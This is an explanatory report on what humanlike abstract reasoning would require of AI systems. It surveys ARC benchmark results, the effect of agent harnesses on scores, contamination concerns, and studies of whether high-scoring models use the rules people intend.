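# What humanlike abstract reasoning would require beyond current AI architectures

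## What is humanlike abstract reasoning, and what is said to be missing from AI?

Abstract reasoning is the ability to find what several cases have in common and apply it to a case that looks different. People do it from very few examples. A child who has seen two or three bridges will also call a plank over a ditch a bridge, and some years later will easily understand what the bridge of a song is.

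Researchers have long disputed whether AI systems can reason this way and what they would need to do so. They have proposed that machines lack concepts rooted in perception, an infant's grasp of objects and number, a flexible sense of analogy, explicit symbols, a model of the world gained by acting in it, or the ability to learn from little data. Many of these proposals date from years when machines did badly on tests of abstraction. The leading models now do well on the best-known of those tests, so the proposals need reassessing.

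### Concepts, abstractions and analogies

A concept is a category together with what a person knows about the things in it. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (Mitchell, 2021) uses the example of a bridge. A computer-vision system of that time could label a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge "a bridge". A person who has the concept can also work out what would happen to a car on a raised drawbridge, or call a leg stretched from the couch to the coffee table a bridge.

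An abstraction is a concept or rule that keeps what several cases share and leaves out their differences. For example, the abstract concept of a bridge leaves out the steel, the river and the traffic, and keeps the idea of something that lets a traveller cross a gap.

Making an analogy means recognizing that two situations share the same relations although their elements differ. A bridge loan is named after one such analogy. A family must pay for its new house in March but will not have the money from the old one until June, so a lender covers the months between. March and June correspond to the two shores, the months without money to the water, and the loan to the span. The loan looks nothing like a bridge, but the comparison shows that a loan due in May would be useless, just like a span that stops short of the far shore.

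According to Mitchell, analogy drives abstraction, because a concept grows when someone maps the essence of an old situation onto a new one. Mitchell quotes the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who goes further and defines a concept as "a package of analogies".

### A puzzle of the ARC kind

Everyday analogies make awkward tests because nobody can list all the knowledge they draw on, so researchers often use artificial puzzles instead. The best known come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of 1,000 puzzles that the software engineer François Chollet introduced in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle gives the solver a few examples, 3.3 on average, of an input grid paired with its output grid. Grids measure between 1×1 and 30×30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver then gets a new input grid and must construct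 the whole output grid, including its height and width. Only an exact match counts, though the original rules allow three tries.

Here is an invented example, smaller and easier than most. Each digit stands for a colour, with 0 for the black background and 3 for green.

```
Example 1            Example 2            Test
3 3 3 0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0 3 3 3        3 3 3 3 0 0 0
3 2 3 0 0 7 0        0 6 0 0 3 4 3        3 0 0 3 0 0 0
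3 3 3 0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0 3 3 3        3 0 8 3 1 0 0


3 3 3 3 0 0 0
output: 2            output: 4            output: ?
```

In both examples the output is a single cell. A solver first has to divide the picture into objects, treating the eight green cells as one frame and the other two coloured cells as dots. This is less trivial than it looks because what counts as an object in an ARC grid can depend on the context, as Arseny Moskvichev and colleagues point out in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023).

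The next step is to propose candidate rules. "Take the dot on the left" fits the first example but fails on the second, where it would give 6. Three other rules fit both examples: take the dot with the lower number, take the dot that has green on all four sides, and take the dot inside the frame. These rules give different results on the test grid. The lower-number rule gives 1. The green-sides rule gives no answer, because the frame is now larger and no dot has green on all four sides. The inside-the-frame rule gives 8.

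A person will almost certainly answer 8, but the two examples do not force that choice. It depends on the solver's priors, which are whatever a learner has before it sees the data of a task, whether built in or learned earlier. A person sees colours, which have no order, and so never considers the rule about lower numbers. People have also understood "inside" since early childhood. A language model usually receives the grid as digits, much as it appears above. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, found that models sometimes base rules on the numerical order of those digits, which the puzzle designers meant as arbitrary labels. The rule the designers had in mind, here "inside the frame", is called the intended rule.

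### What a current AI system consists of

In the narrow sense, an architecture is how the parts of a neural network are connected. The AI systems under discussion in 2026 have two more components built on top of the network, and both affect how well the systems reason.

The network is a transformer. It receives a text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through many layers. In each layer every position gathers information from the positions before it and gives more weight to those that bear on its own content, an operation that engineers call attention. At the end the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training means running the network over an enormous amount of text and adjusting its weights, the tunable numbers inside it, so as to minimise

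−Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

which is large when the network gave a low probability to the token x_t that really followed. Images can enter the same row as small patches, each with its own list of numbers. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, use "large language model" for any large transformer of this sort, whether it handles words, code, pictures or commands to tools. To such a model the puzzle above is the beginning of a text, and the solution is its continuation. Ordinarily the weights do not change while it answers.

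In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, and training raises the probability of the steps in the successful attempts. This produces a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It may propose the left-hand dot, find that the second example rules it out, and try something else. When the reward depends only on the final answer, the model gets the same reward whether it reaches 8 through "inside the frame" or through some accident of the digits.

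The model runs inside ordinary software called a harness. Van Duijn and colleagues define an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness determines what the model sees, which tools it may call and where state is stored, and it calls the model repeatedly until the job is finished. The mathematician Shurui Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, defines a harness as context management. A model with a tool for running Python can turn each candidate rule into a short program and check it against the examples. Memory matters more in long tasks. ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of Chollet's test, replaces the grid puzzles with games, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* covers two harnesses for it. One carries forward notes that the model has chosen to keep, and the other preserves the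 model's reasoning and condenses long conversations. So anyone who claims that AI lacks some ingredient has to specify whether it is missing from the network, from the network after training to reason, or from the whole system, including the harness.

### Where the lists of missing ingredients come from

The best-known lists of what AI is missing are older than reasoning models. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016; published in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2017), Lake, Ullman and colleagues mostly discussed networks that learned a single task, such as recognising objects in photographs or playing one Atari game. They objected that these networks recognise patterns, whereas people build models that explain what they see.

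Two of the proposed ingredients appear early in a child's life. One is intuitive physics. At about two months, infants expect objects to persist, move along smooth paths and not pass through each other. The other is intuitive psychology, the expectation that agents have goals and pursue them efficiently. Three more ingredients concern learning. Compositionality means building new ideas from old parts, as when someone sees an unfamiliar two-wheeled vehicle as wheels, a platform, a post and handlebars. Causality means modelling how something is produced as well as how it looks, for example the pen strokes that form a letter. Learning to learn means that earlier tasks make later ones quicker to learn.

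For Lake and colleagues, these ingredients may be innate or learned from experience, as long as a person has them by the time they encounter a new letter or game. Lake and colleagues did not claim that anyone must program them in.

Chollet went further in 2019. He argued that a learner can get nothing from data without assumptions about it, so people's ability to generalise comes from the assumptions they are born with. He based his list of these assumptions on core knowledge, the theory of Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues that human thought rests on early systems for objects, agents, number and space. ARC puzzles are meant to require only this knowledge, without language or familiarity with things such as arrows, cats or dogs. Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns rather than by its skill, and he held that general AI systems should hard-code core knowledge. He also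 reported that no existing machine-learning technique, including deep learning, seemed able to approach ARC. He thought a human-level solver would have a range close to that of human thought, but called this "highly speculative" because ARC might turn out to have unintelligent shortcuts.

Two years later, Mitchell reviewed three families of methods in the field. Symbolic programs, including structure mapping and Copycat, a hybrid by Mitchell and Hofstadter, work with explicit concepts and relations. People can follow these programs' reasoning but have to supply and organise the knowledge.

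Neural networks learn from raw data, but they need a lot of it and are prone to shortcuts. Mitchell's example of a shortcut comes from RAVEN, a set of 70,000 puzzles in the style of an intelligence test, each with eight possible answers. The designers made every wrong answer by changing one attribute of the right one, so picking the most common value of each attribute revealed the right answer. A network given only the eight answers scored about 90 percent.

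The third family, program induction, treats a concept as a short program and searches for one that fits the examples. Such programs are readable and reusable, but people must design the language they are written in, and the search quickly becomes enormous. One system worked on Bongard problems, where the task is to find what distinguishes six pictures from six others. Its language covered only 39 of the original 100 problems, and the system found a fitting rule for 35 of those, using up to 300,000 samples for each.

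Mitchell concluded that no AI system of the time came anywhere close to humanlike abstraction or analogy. The results of the 2020 ARC contest supported this conclusion, as the best entries solved about 20 percent of the hidden puzzles and none used a method likely to generalise.

These judgments concern the machines of 2016, 2019 and 2021. Reasoning models have since exceeded human performance on ARC-AGI-1, as Beger and colleagues note, and the news site The Decoder describes both ARC-AGI-1 and its successor, ARC-AGI-2, as effectively saturated. The ingredients may still matter, because a system can acquire them in training even if nobody built them in. *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2023) raised that possibility for core knowledge, given how much human writing language models are trained on. Researchers are also still adding to the list of missing abilities. *ARCANA* (October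 2026), a benchmark, tests "far analogy", the mapping of abstract relations across distant domains, and concludes from the models' lower scores that this remains an open problem.

### Three senses of "require"

The claim that abstract reasoning requires some ingredient can mean that no system will solve the problems without it. It can also mean that a system without it might solve them, but not by using the concepts people use. For example, if the test grid above had a 1 inside the frame and an 8 outside, a solver that relies on which number is lower would be right without any idea of inside and outside. Or the claim can mean that no system without the ingredient will learn to solve the problems from roughly as much experience as a person has.

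Lake and colleagues used the Atari game Frostbite to argue that humanlike AI needs intuitive physics, intuitive psychology and causal models. In the game, the player hops between drifting ice floes to build an igloo while avoiding bears and snow geese. Lake and colleagues compared human players with the deep Q-network (DQN), which starts with almost no knowledge and learns by trial and error which action earns the most points on each screen. After about 924 hours of play, the DQN reached less than 10 percent of the score of a professional gamer who had practised for about two hours.

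However, a system can get a high score at Frostbite without built-in intuitive physics. Later variants of the same method, which reused past experience more cleverly and shared parameters more efficiently, reached 83 and then 96 percent of the professional's score, though nobody had built knowledge of objects or agents into them. The variants may have learned to see stable objects by themselves, but Lake and colleagues thought it unlikely that the original network had.

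The proposal holds up much better as a claim about learning from a human amount of experience. One of the improved networks scored below 3.5 percent of the professional's score after two hours, compared with about 1.5 percent for random play. It reached 19 percent after 116 hours and 46 percent after 231. Ullman and Tenenbaum, two of the paper's four authors, each watched about two minutes of expert play and then matched or beat the professional's average within 20 minutes of practice.

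The gap in hours shows that the network lacked something people bring to the game, but not that the missing thing is intuitive physics. A reviewer of an early draft objected that people come to Frostbite after years of solving other problems while the network starts with nothing, so the two are hardly doing the same task. Lake and colleagues agreed that people never start from scratch and took this as their own point. That seems right, but it leaves open whether the head start has to come from the ingredients on their list or whether enough earlier experience of some other kind would do. Long prior experience is not always necessary, either. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC contests, lists a system called CompressARC that solves roughly 20 to 34 percent of ARC-AGI-1 with no pretraining and no data from outside the puzzle at hand.

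A person playing Frostbite can immediately switch to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score or touching every ice floe exactly once. The DQN would need retraining for each new goal, so its score on the usual goal is poor evidence that it has the concept of an ice floe.

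## How well do current systems score on tests of abstract reasoning?

On the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the best machine score rose from about 20 percent in 2020 to 98.5 percent in 2026. The 2020 contest winner searched by brute force through combinations of hand-written grid operations, and most entrants used similar methods for the next three years. In 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop started the ARC Prize contests, with more than $1 million in prizes. The top score that year was 53.5 percent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It was achieved with test-time training, which updates a model's weights on the examples in each puzzle before the model answers it.

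Shortly after the contest closed, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76 percent at an estimated $200 per puzzle and 88 percent at an estimated $20,000 per puzzle. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes this as the first time a machine passed the nominal human baseline. The version that customers could use, o3-medium, scored only 53 percent, about level with the contest winner.

Human scores depend on who takes the test. Two people scored 97 and 98 percent on the private puzzles, while a New York University study put human performance at 84 percent. In *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, Mitchell suspects that this figure is linked to the 85 percent required for the contest's grand prize, but the organisers explained only that 85 was high enough to count as solving the test and low enough to allow for its flaws. ARC Prize's *Results* now lists models from OpenAI, Google and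 Anthropic at 98.5 percent each, so ARC-AGI-1 no longer separates the best systems.

### The harder grid puzzles

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but requires longer chains of reasoning. A puzzle may require the solver to apply several rules in sequence, or to work out what a shape means when it is used as a symbol. People take about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the older puzzles.

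The organisers of ARC-AGI-2 had between two and ten people attempt each puzzle and kept the puzzles that at least two of them solved. This is the sense in which they say that people can solve 100 percent of the test. An ordinary person would score lower, because a puzzle that eight out of ten people failed could stay in.

The winner of the 2025 contest scored 24.03 percent at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won a year later with 91.25 percent and that three other teams also passed 85 percent. Contest entries run without internet access, which rules out commercial models such as GPT and Claude. These models score slightly higher on a separate set of puzzles, where GPT-5.6 reached 92.5 percent in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 reached 95.8 percent in November.

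In January 2026, the contest's organisers wrote in *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) that reaching 85 percent accuracy was now only a matter of engineering, but that closing the gap in efficiency would take fundamental science and new ideas. The contest entry described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) suggests that engineering can also improve efficiency a great deal. It scored 87.22 percent on the contest's provisional leaderboard, using four L4 graphics chips for twelve hours. Several copies of an open-source language model write and test small programs for each puzzle, and a further step revises their answers. To fit the model onto the chips, Frieder removed parts of the network and stored much of the rest at three bits per weight. Frieder credits the result to many such choices rather than to a single idea. The organisers'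 forecast looks too pessimistic about dollars and hardware, though they may have had a stricter standard of efficiency in mind, closer to a person's.

### What a hidden test set protects against

A score is hard to interpret without knowing which puzzle set it comes from. In June 2024, a widely read thread announced that a method built on GPT-4o had scored 51 percent on the ARC "test set", when the previous best was 34 percent. Mitchell explains that the thread confused the public evaluation puzzles with the private ones.

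Anyone can download and practise on the public puzzles. The semi-private ones are unpublished, but testing a commercial model means sending them to the company's servers, where they could leak, so ARC Prize sets data-retention conditions. The contest is decided on the private puzzles, and the entries run offline. All the commercial models' scores above are from the semi-private set, so Chen's 91.25 percent and GPT-6.2's 95.8 percent come from different puzzles.

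Keeping puzzles secret stops a model from memorising their answers, but a developer can still train it on millions of similar puzzles. A model can invent puzzles in the ARC style and solve them, a program can check the answers, and the developer can then train the model on the reasoning that worked. After enough of this training, a hidden puzzle may require very little new thinking. The Foundation believes that something like this happened with both grid tests, whether or not anyone intended it.

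In a published test from late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received ARC puzzles as digits, with a prompt that mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model nevertheless wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, the colours ARC assigns to those digits. This is good evidence that the model's training data included ARC material. It is much weaker evidence that this raised its score, because the colour code is public and knowing it does not solve a puzzle. Nobody has shown how much the familiarity affected the score.

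### Games without instructions

The Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of games, in March 2026. On each turn the player sees a 64×64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and takes one action. Depending on the game, the player can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Like the grid puzzles, the games avoid language and familiar pictures.

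The designers also tried to make practice less useful. The 55 semi-private and 55 private games are harder than the 25 public ones and deliberately unlike them. To check that two games were different enough, the designers looked for a single program that could solve both. If that program was less than about half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people. For level l of a game, let h be the human baseline and a the number of actions the AI system took. The level score is

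S_l = min(1.15, h/a)²,

and a level that the system does not finish scores zero. Later levels count for more, since level l has weight l. If a game has n levels and the system finishes the first k, the game score is the smaller of two numbers:

(1 + … + k) / (1 + … + n) and (1·S_1 + … + n·S_n) / (1 + … + n).

The total is the average over all games.

Suppose people need 30 actions for the fourth level of a five-level game and an AI system needs 40. The system's score for that level is the square of 30/40, or about 0.56. The level has 4/15 of the weight, so it adds 15 percentage points to the game score, compared with almost 27 for a system that matched the human baseline. If the system matched people on the first three levels and never finished the fifth, it would score 40 + 15 = 55 percent for the game. Squaring the ratio penalizes extra actions heavily. With 60 actions on the fourth level,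 twice the human number, the system would have scored only 0.25 on that level. The testers stop a system once it has used five times the human number of actions.

Ten people try each game, and the human baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed it. People who got stuck do not count towards the baseline, but an AI system that gets stuck scores zero. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester would score 48 percent on the public games, so a system that scores 100 percent is well ahead of the average tester.

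A system can score 100 percent without matching people on every level. As long as it finishes the game, it can make up for a slow level by beating the baseline on another, where it can earn more than full marks. The formula counts only moves, so a system may write thousands of words of reasoning before each one without lowering its score.

### The same model at 62.7 and 99.9 percent

At launch, the best commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored about 0.5 percent on the semi-private games. A system could get that score by matching people on the first level of four of the 55 games and completing no other levels. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 percent in early July. Later that month, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

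OpenAI suspected that the official harness was lowering its model's score. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, which is enough for little more than forty frames of 4,096 cells each. OpenAI changed two settings, keeping the reasoning and summarising old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. The Foundation replied that a standard setup without any provider's special settings keeps comparisons fair, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

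By September the Foundation was publishing results for two harnesses: the Standard harness, which keeps only a model's notes between moves, and the Provider Adapter, which keeps its reasoning. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's new model scored 62.7 percent with the first and 99.9 percent with the second. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. The gap between the harnesses persists in the figures that Faisal and ARC Prize give for later models:

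| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

(The Foundation's results table does not label the harness behind Claude Fable 5.2's 97.7 percent, but it lists the adapter scores of the other models.)

The harness even changes which model ranks first. Claude Fable 5.2 leads by more than ten points under the standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads under the adapter.

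TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although the two scores came from different harnesses. It adds that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 percent in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", far above its best result in the standard harness. But the headline goes too far, because the model mattered as well as the harness. In the standard harness alone, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent. And when OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol much the same kind of memory, it reached only 38.3 percent, on easier games.

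One objection to some harnesses is that a person can write the solution into them. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while looking at three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. Scores on the public games are especially susceptible to this problem. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reports a score of 99 percent on those games with models that did poorly in the official setup.

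The settings that OpenAI changed, by contrast, contain nothing about the games and are the ones it uses in its ordinary products. The adapter score seems the better guide to what a complete AI system can do. The standard score is more useful for comparing how models perform with little memory.

GPT-6 Astra's run in the adapter scored higher than its run in the standard harness and cost less, at $18,817 (about $340 per game) against $26,098. People are still much cheaper, at roughly $20 a game. The Foundation paid its testers $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they solved, and they got through about nine games on average.

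Contest entries must use far less computing power. Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest with a score of 72.56 percent, Faisal reports, and the $700,000 grand prize for that track remains unclaimed.

### What the scores refute

Language models trained with deep learning now solve nearly all of ARC-AGI-1, so the doubts Chollet raised about the method in 2019 have not held up. Frieder's entry scored 75.56 percent on the provisional ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard without training on the test games. It starts from an open-source language model, and it is useful evidence because its method is public.

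In April 2026 the Foundation made a more careful claim, that reasoning models do well only where their training covers the subject and their answers can be checked exactly, whereas human reasoning has no such limit. It cited scores below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3 as a sign of how far machines still had to go. Less than five months later, GPT-6 Astra nearly completed the benchmark's hidden games. Its score is consistent with two explanations. The model may be able to handle games unlike any it has trained on, or OpenAI may have trained it on so many invented games that the hidden ones were no longer very new to it.

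Which explanation is right hardly matters for the claim that a machine needs some further ingredient to solve the problems, because if these systems lack a proposed ingredient, then solving ARC does not require it. The explanation matters a great deal for the claim about learning from as little experience as people have. The human testers had no training on such games and one attempt at each, and ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a system takes in a game but not its earlier practice.

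## Do high-scoring models use the concepts people use?

A solver can get a puzzle right without using the concept it was built around. Psychologists therefore separate performance, the score on a test, from competence, the general ability the test's designers want to measure. The network that scored about 90 percent on RAVEN without seeing the questions performed well without having that competence. Conversely, a person who understands an ARC rule but miscolours one cell gets no credit for that attempt.

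### How people find a rule

In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 260 people up to 75 ARC puzzles each, from a set they call CogARC, and logged every click. A supervised group of 40 solved 89.5 percent of the puzzles within three attempts, and an online group of 220 solved 80.1 percent. Roughly 70 percent of people solved the median puzzle on their first attempt.

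People seem to work out most of the rule before they start drawing. In the online group, the median time before the first edit was 25 seconds, and people waited longer on harder puzzles (correlation 0.69). Difficulty was unrelated to how directly they drew once they had begun, the size of the grid, or the number of colours. So a puzzle's difficulty for people comes mainly from its rule. Over the session people got faster but slightly less accurate, which suggests that solving one puzzle did not help them much with the next.

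People also get rules wrong, often in the same way. In one puzzle, the solver has to complete a rotating pattern. On the first attempt, 54 people drew the right grid, but more people drew one of three particular wrong grids. When many people independently draw the same wrong grid, they have probably inferred the same wrong rule. A fair comparison with machines therefore also has to count the unintended rules that people use.

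### Right answers from unintended rules

Beger and colleagues made this comparison on ConceptARC, which Moskvichev and colleagues built in 2023 around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside", "above and below" and "count". Each concept has ten puzzles that use it in different ways, and each puzzle has three test grids, for 480 tests in total. The designers kept the puzzles easy for people so that a failure would point to trouble with the concept rather than with following many steps.

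The models were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all reasoning models from 2025. Each had one attempt per test and had to give its rule in words along with the answer grid. With the grids written as digits, o3 solved 77.1 percent of the tests, Gemini 66.0 percent and Claude 60.2 percent. People had solved 73 percent in the original ConceptARC study. The team then sorted the rules by hand. A rule counted as unintended if it fitted all the examples but was not the intended one, and as incorrect if it did not fit them.

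In one puzzle, the grid contains several coloured shapes, and the solver has to remove the top and bottom ones. A human participant and Claude both gave almost exactly this rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes from smallest to largest, break ties by the number that stands for each shape's colour, and remove the first two. The top and bottom shapes happened to come first in this order in the examples but not in the test grid, so Gemini's answer was wrong. o3's rule was to remove every shape of the smallest size, which did not fit all the examples.

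A strange rule can give the right answer. One puzzle asks for the colour in the middle of the input. Claude's rule, which produced the correct output, was to find the colour numbers that occur least often and return the second smallest, or the only one if there was just one. If the designers had numbered the colours differently, this rule might have picked another colour, while a person looking at the picture would still have chosen the middle one.

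| Solver | Tests solved | Share of correct answers with an unintended or incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 77.1% | 32% |
| o3, text with Python | 75.6% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text with Python | 60.4% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text with Python | 55.0% | 19% |
| People, pictures | 73% | 7% |

The unintended rules also lowered o3's score. The percentages that Beger and colleagues report imply that, in the run with Python, o3 stated the intended rule on about 275 of the 480 tests and got 96 percent of those grids right. When it stated an unintended rule that fitted the examples, it got only about 55 percent of the grids right.

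The human figure of 7 percent is less certain than the others. For about 19 percent of people's correct answers, the rule they gave was missing or too unclear to classify, and nobody collected rules for their wrong answers. Leaving out the unclassifiable rules raises the human figure to 9 percent. If all of those rules were unintended, the figure would be 26 percent, about the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, since a careless description is weak evidence of an unintended rule, but the true gap could be somewhat smaller than the one in the table.

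A model's stated rule might also differ from what produced its answer. The team checked whether each grid matched the stated rule, and for o3 on text, 98 percent did. This is decent evidence that the rules are informative, though a model could still reach an answer one way and state a different rule that happens to give the same grid.

Sorting the rules required judgment. Four annotators who independently classified a sample agreed with each other 85 percent of the time on average. Some of the rules classed as unintended also look much better than others. On an "inside and outside" puzzle, Gemini treated a cell as outside if it touched empty cells connected to the edge of the grid. The team counted this rule as unintended because it is defined by neighbouring cells rather than a container. But it is close to how a mathematician might define "outside", and unlike Gemini's rule about colour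 numbers, it would work on most new grids.

Several rules can fit the same examples, so a solver that picks an unintended one has made no logical mistake. Beger and colleagues therefore measure which rule a solver prefers and do not call unintended rules that fit the examples incorrect. Their data also suggest that the models often have the intended concept available. Across four text runs with different settings, o3 stated the intended rule at least once on 412 of the 480 tests. When the team ran each model three times on 48 tests, a model's rules fell into the same category all three times in only about 55 percent of cases. It seems these models could often find the rule a person would choose but lacked a person's strong preference for it.

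### Digits and pictures

People saw the puzzles as pictures, while the models in the table read digits. People given rows of digits might also notice which number is larger. Nobody has tested this, so part of the difference between people's rules and the models' may come from the format. This matters less for Beger and colleagues' main point, that a high score on digits is not enough to show humanlike abstraction.

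They also ran a small experiment to test how much models depend on the digits, replacing the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "?" in the puzzles they gave GPT-5.2. On the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, it scored 77 and 81 percent in two runs with digits, but 63 and 67 percent with symbols. On ARC-AGI-2, its score fell from about 23 percent to about 15. A solver that used only shapes, colours and positions should have scored the same with symbols as with digits. The team concludes that training on ARC puzzles had fitted the model too closely to the digits. Another possibility is that the model reads grids of digits more accurately because it has seen many more of them, in which case the drop is weak evidence about its rules. Either way, GPT-5.2 still solved more than 60 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles when the colours had no numerical order, so tricks with that order cannot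 explain most of its success.

The other way to equalise the format is to give the models pictures, but their scores then fall sharply. o3 solved 5.6 percent of the ConceptARC tests from images, Claude 5.2 percent and Gemini 4.2 percent. With Python, o3 could analyse the images using computer-vision software and reached 29.2 percent, while Claude and Gemini stayed below 7 percent.

The models' grasp of the rules fell much less than their accuracy. With Python, o3 stated the intended rule on about 57 percent of the text tests and 40.0 percent of the image tests, a drop of 17 points, while its accuracy fell by 46 points. Its 40.0 percent on the image tests was well above the share it solved. Gemini stated the intended rule on 23.5 percent of the image tests and solved 5.8 percent.

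Much of the trouble with images came from misreading the grid. The models often misjudged its dimensions or put an object slightly out of place. The team found such visual errors in 49 percent of the o3 image answers that it could assess, and in 77 percent of Gemini's. Accuracy alone therefore overstates how humanlike o3's rules were on text and considerably understates what the model understood on images.

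Pictures sometimes help models. On *ARCANA*, the benchmark of far analogies, most models scored lower when they received images along with the text, but models solved partly different puzzles in the two formats. With images, for example, Gemini did much better on puzzles about an electric clock, and GPT did much better on puzzles about a pendulum.

### One rule, five uses

A person who understands a rule can usually do more with it than fill in one grid. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that a short exam can test people's understanding because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, predictable ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will expose the mistake.

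They put the argument formally. Let X be all the texts that bear on a concept. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that labels each text in X as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct one. Let F_h be the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone set S is a minimal set of questions such that

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

A person who answers every question in S correctly must therefore have the right interpretation. A model might answer them all correctly with an interpretation outside F_h, one that no person would hold, and still be wrong on other questions. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake Potemkin villages.

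"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 percent of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40 percent of the tasks that required them to produce or edit an example. In the paper's best-known example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then acknowledged that it did not. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old by now, but the method is easy to reuse.

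Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, applied it to the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. For each puzzle they have one program that carries out the rule and another that generates new examples of it, so a computer can mark the answers. The model sees the usual examples and must then use the rule in five ways. With the rule "output the dot inside the frame" from the puzzle near the start of this report, the five would go roughly like this:

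- Definition: write a Python program that returns the enclosed dot for any grid of this type.
- Classification: look at five pairs of grids and decide which of them follow the rule. A pair that shows 8 inside the frame and gives 1 as the output does not. The model must judge all five correctly.
- Constrained generation: invent a new grid with a frame and dots, and give its output.
- Editing: repair a pair that breaks the rule, for instance by changing the output from 1 to 8, without altering the grids too much.
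- Inversion: start from an output, such as a single 5, and draw an input that would produce it.

The team also made 50 new puzzles by hand, to see how models do on material they cannot have met in training.

| Model | Answer grids, public puzzles | All five uses, public puzzles | Answer grids, new puzzles | All five uses, new puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 58% | 45% | 4% |
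| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 38% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 47% | 31% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73% | 21% | 24% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63% | 39% | 17% | 2% |

The drops are large, but even a solver that understood everything and only occasionally slipped would pass all five tests less often than any single test. On the public puzzles, GPT-5.4 scored between 74 and 85 percent on each use, close to its 84 percent on answer grids. If success on one use were independent of success on another, multiplying these scores would give a combined score of 34 percent, but the actual score was 47 percent.

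To separate ordinary slips from real inconsistency, Beger, Yi and Mitchell retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed all five uses. Trying each use once exposed at least one failure in 25.5 percent of trials, while trying a single use five times did so in 20.2 percent. Most of these failures would therefore have shown up from repeating a single use. Excluding constrained generation, one of the five uses, narrows the difference to 15.0 versus 14.4 percent. These results are good evidence that the model was unreliable, but only weak evidence that it understood a rule for one purpose and not for another.

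The test measures something that answer-grid scores don't. Kimi scored almost ten points below MiniMax on answer grids but passed all five uses nearly twice as often.

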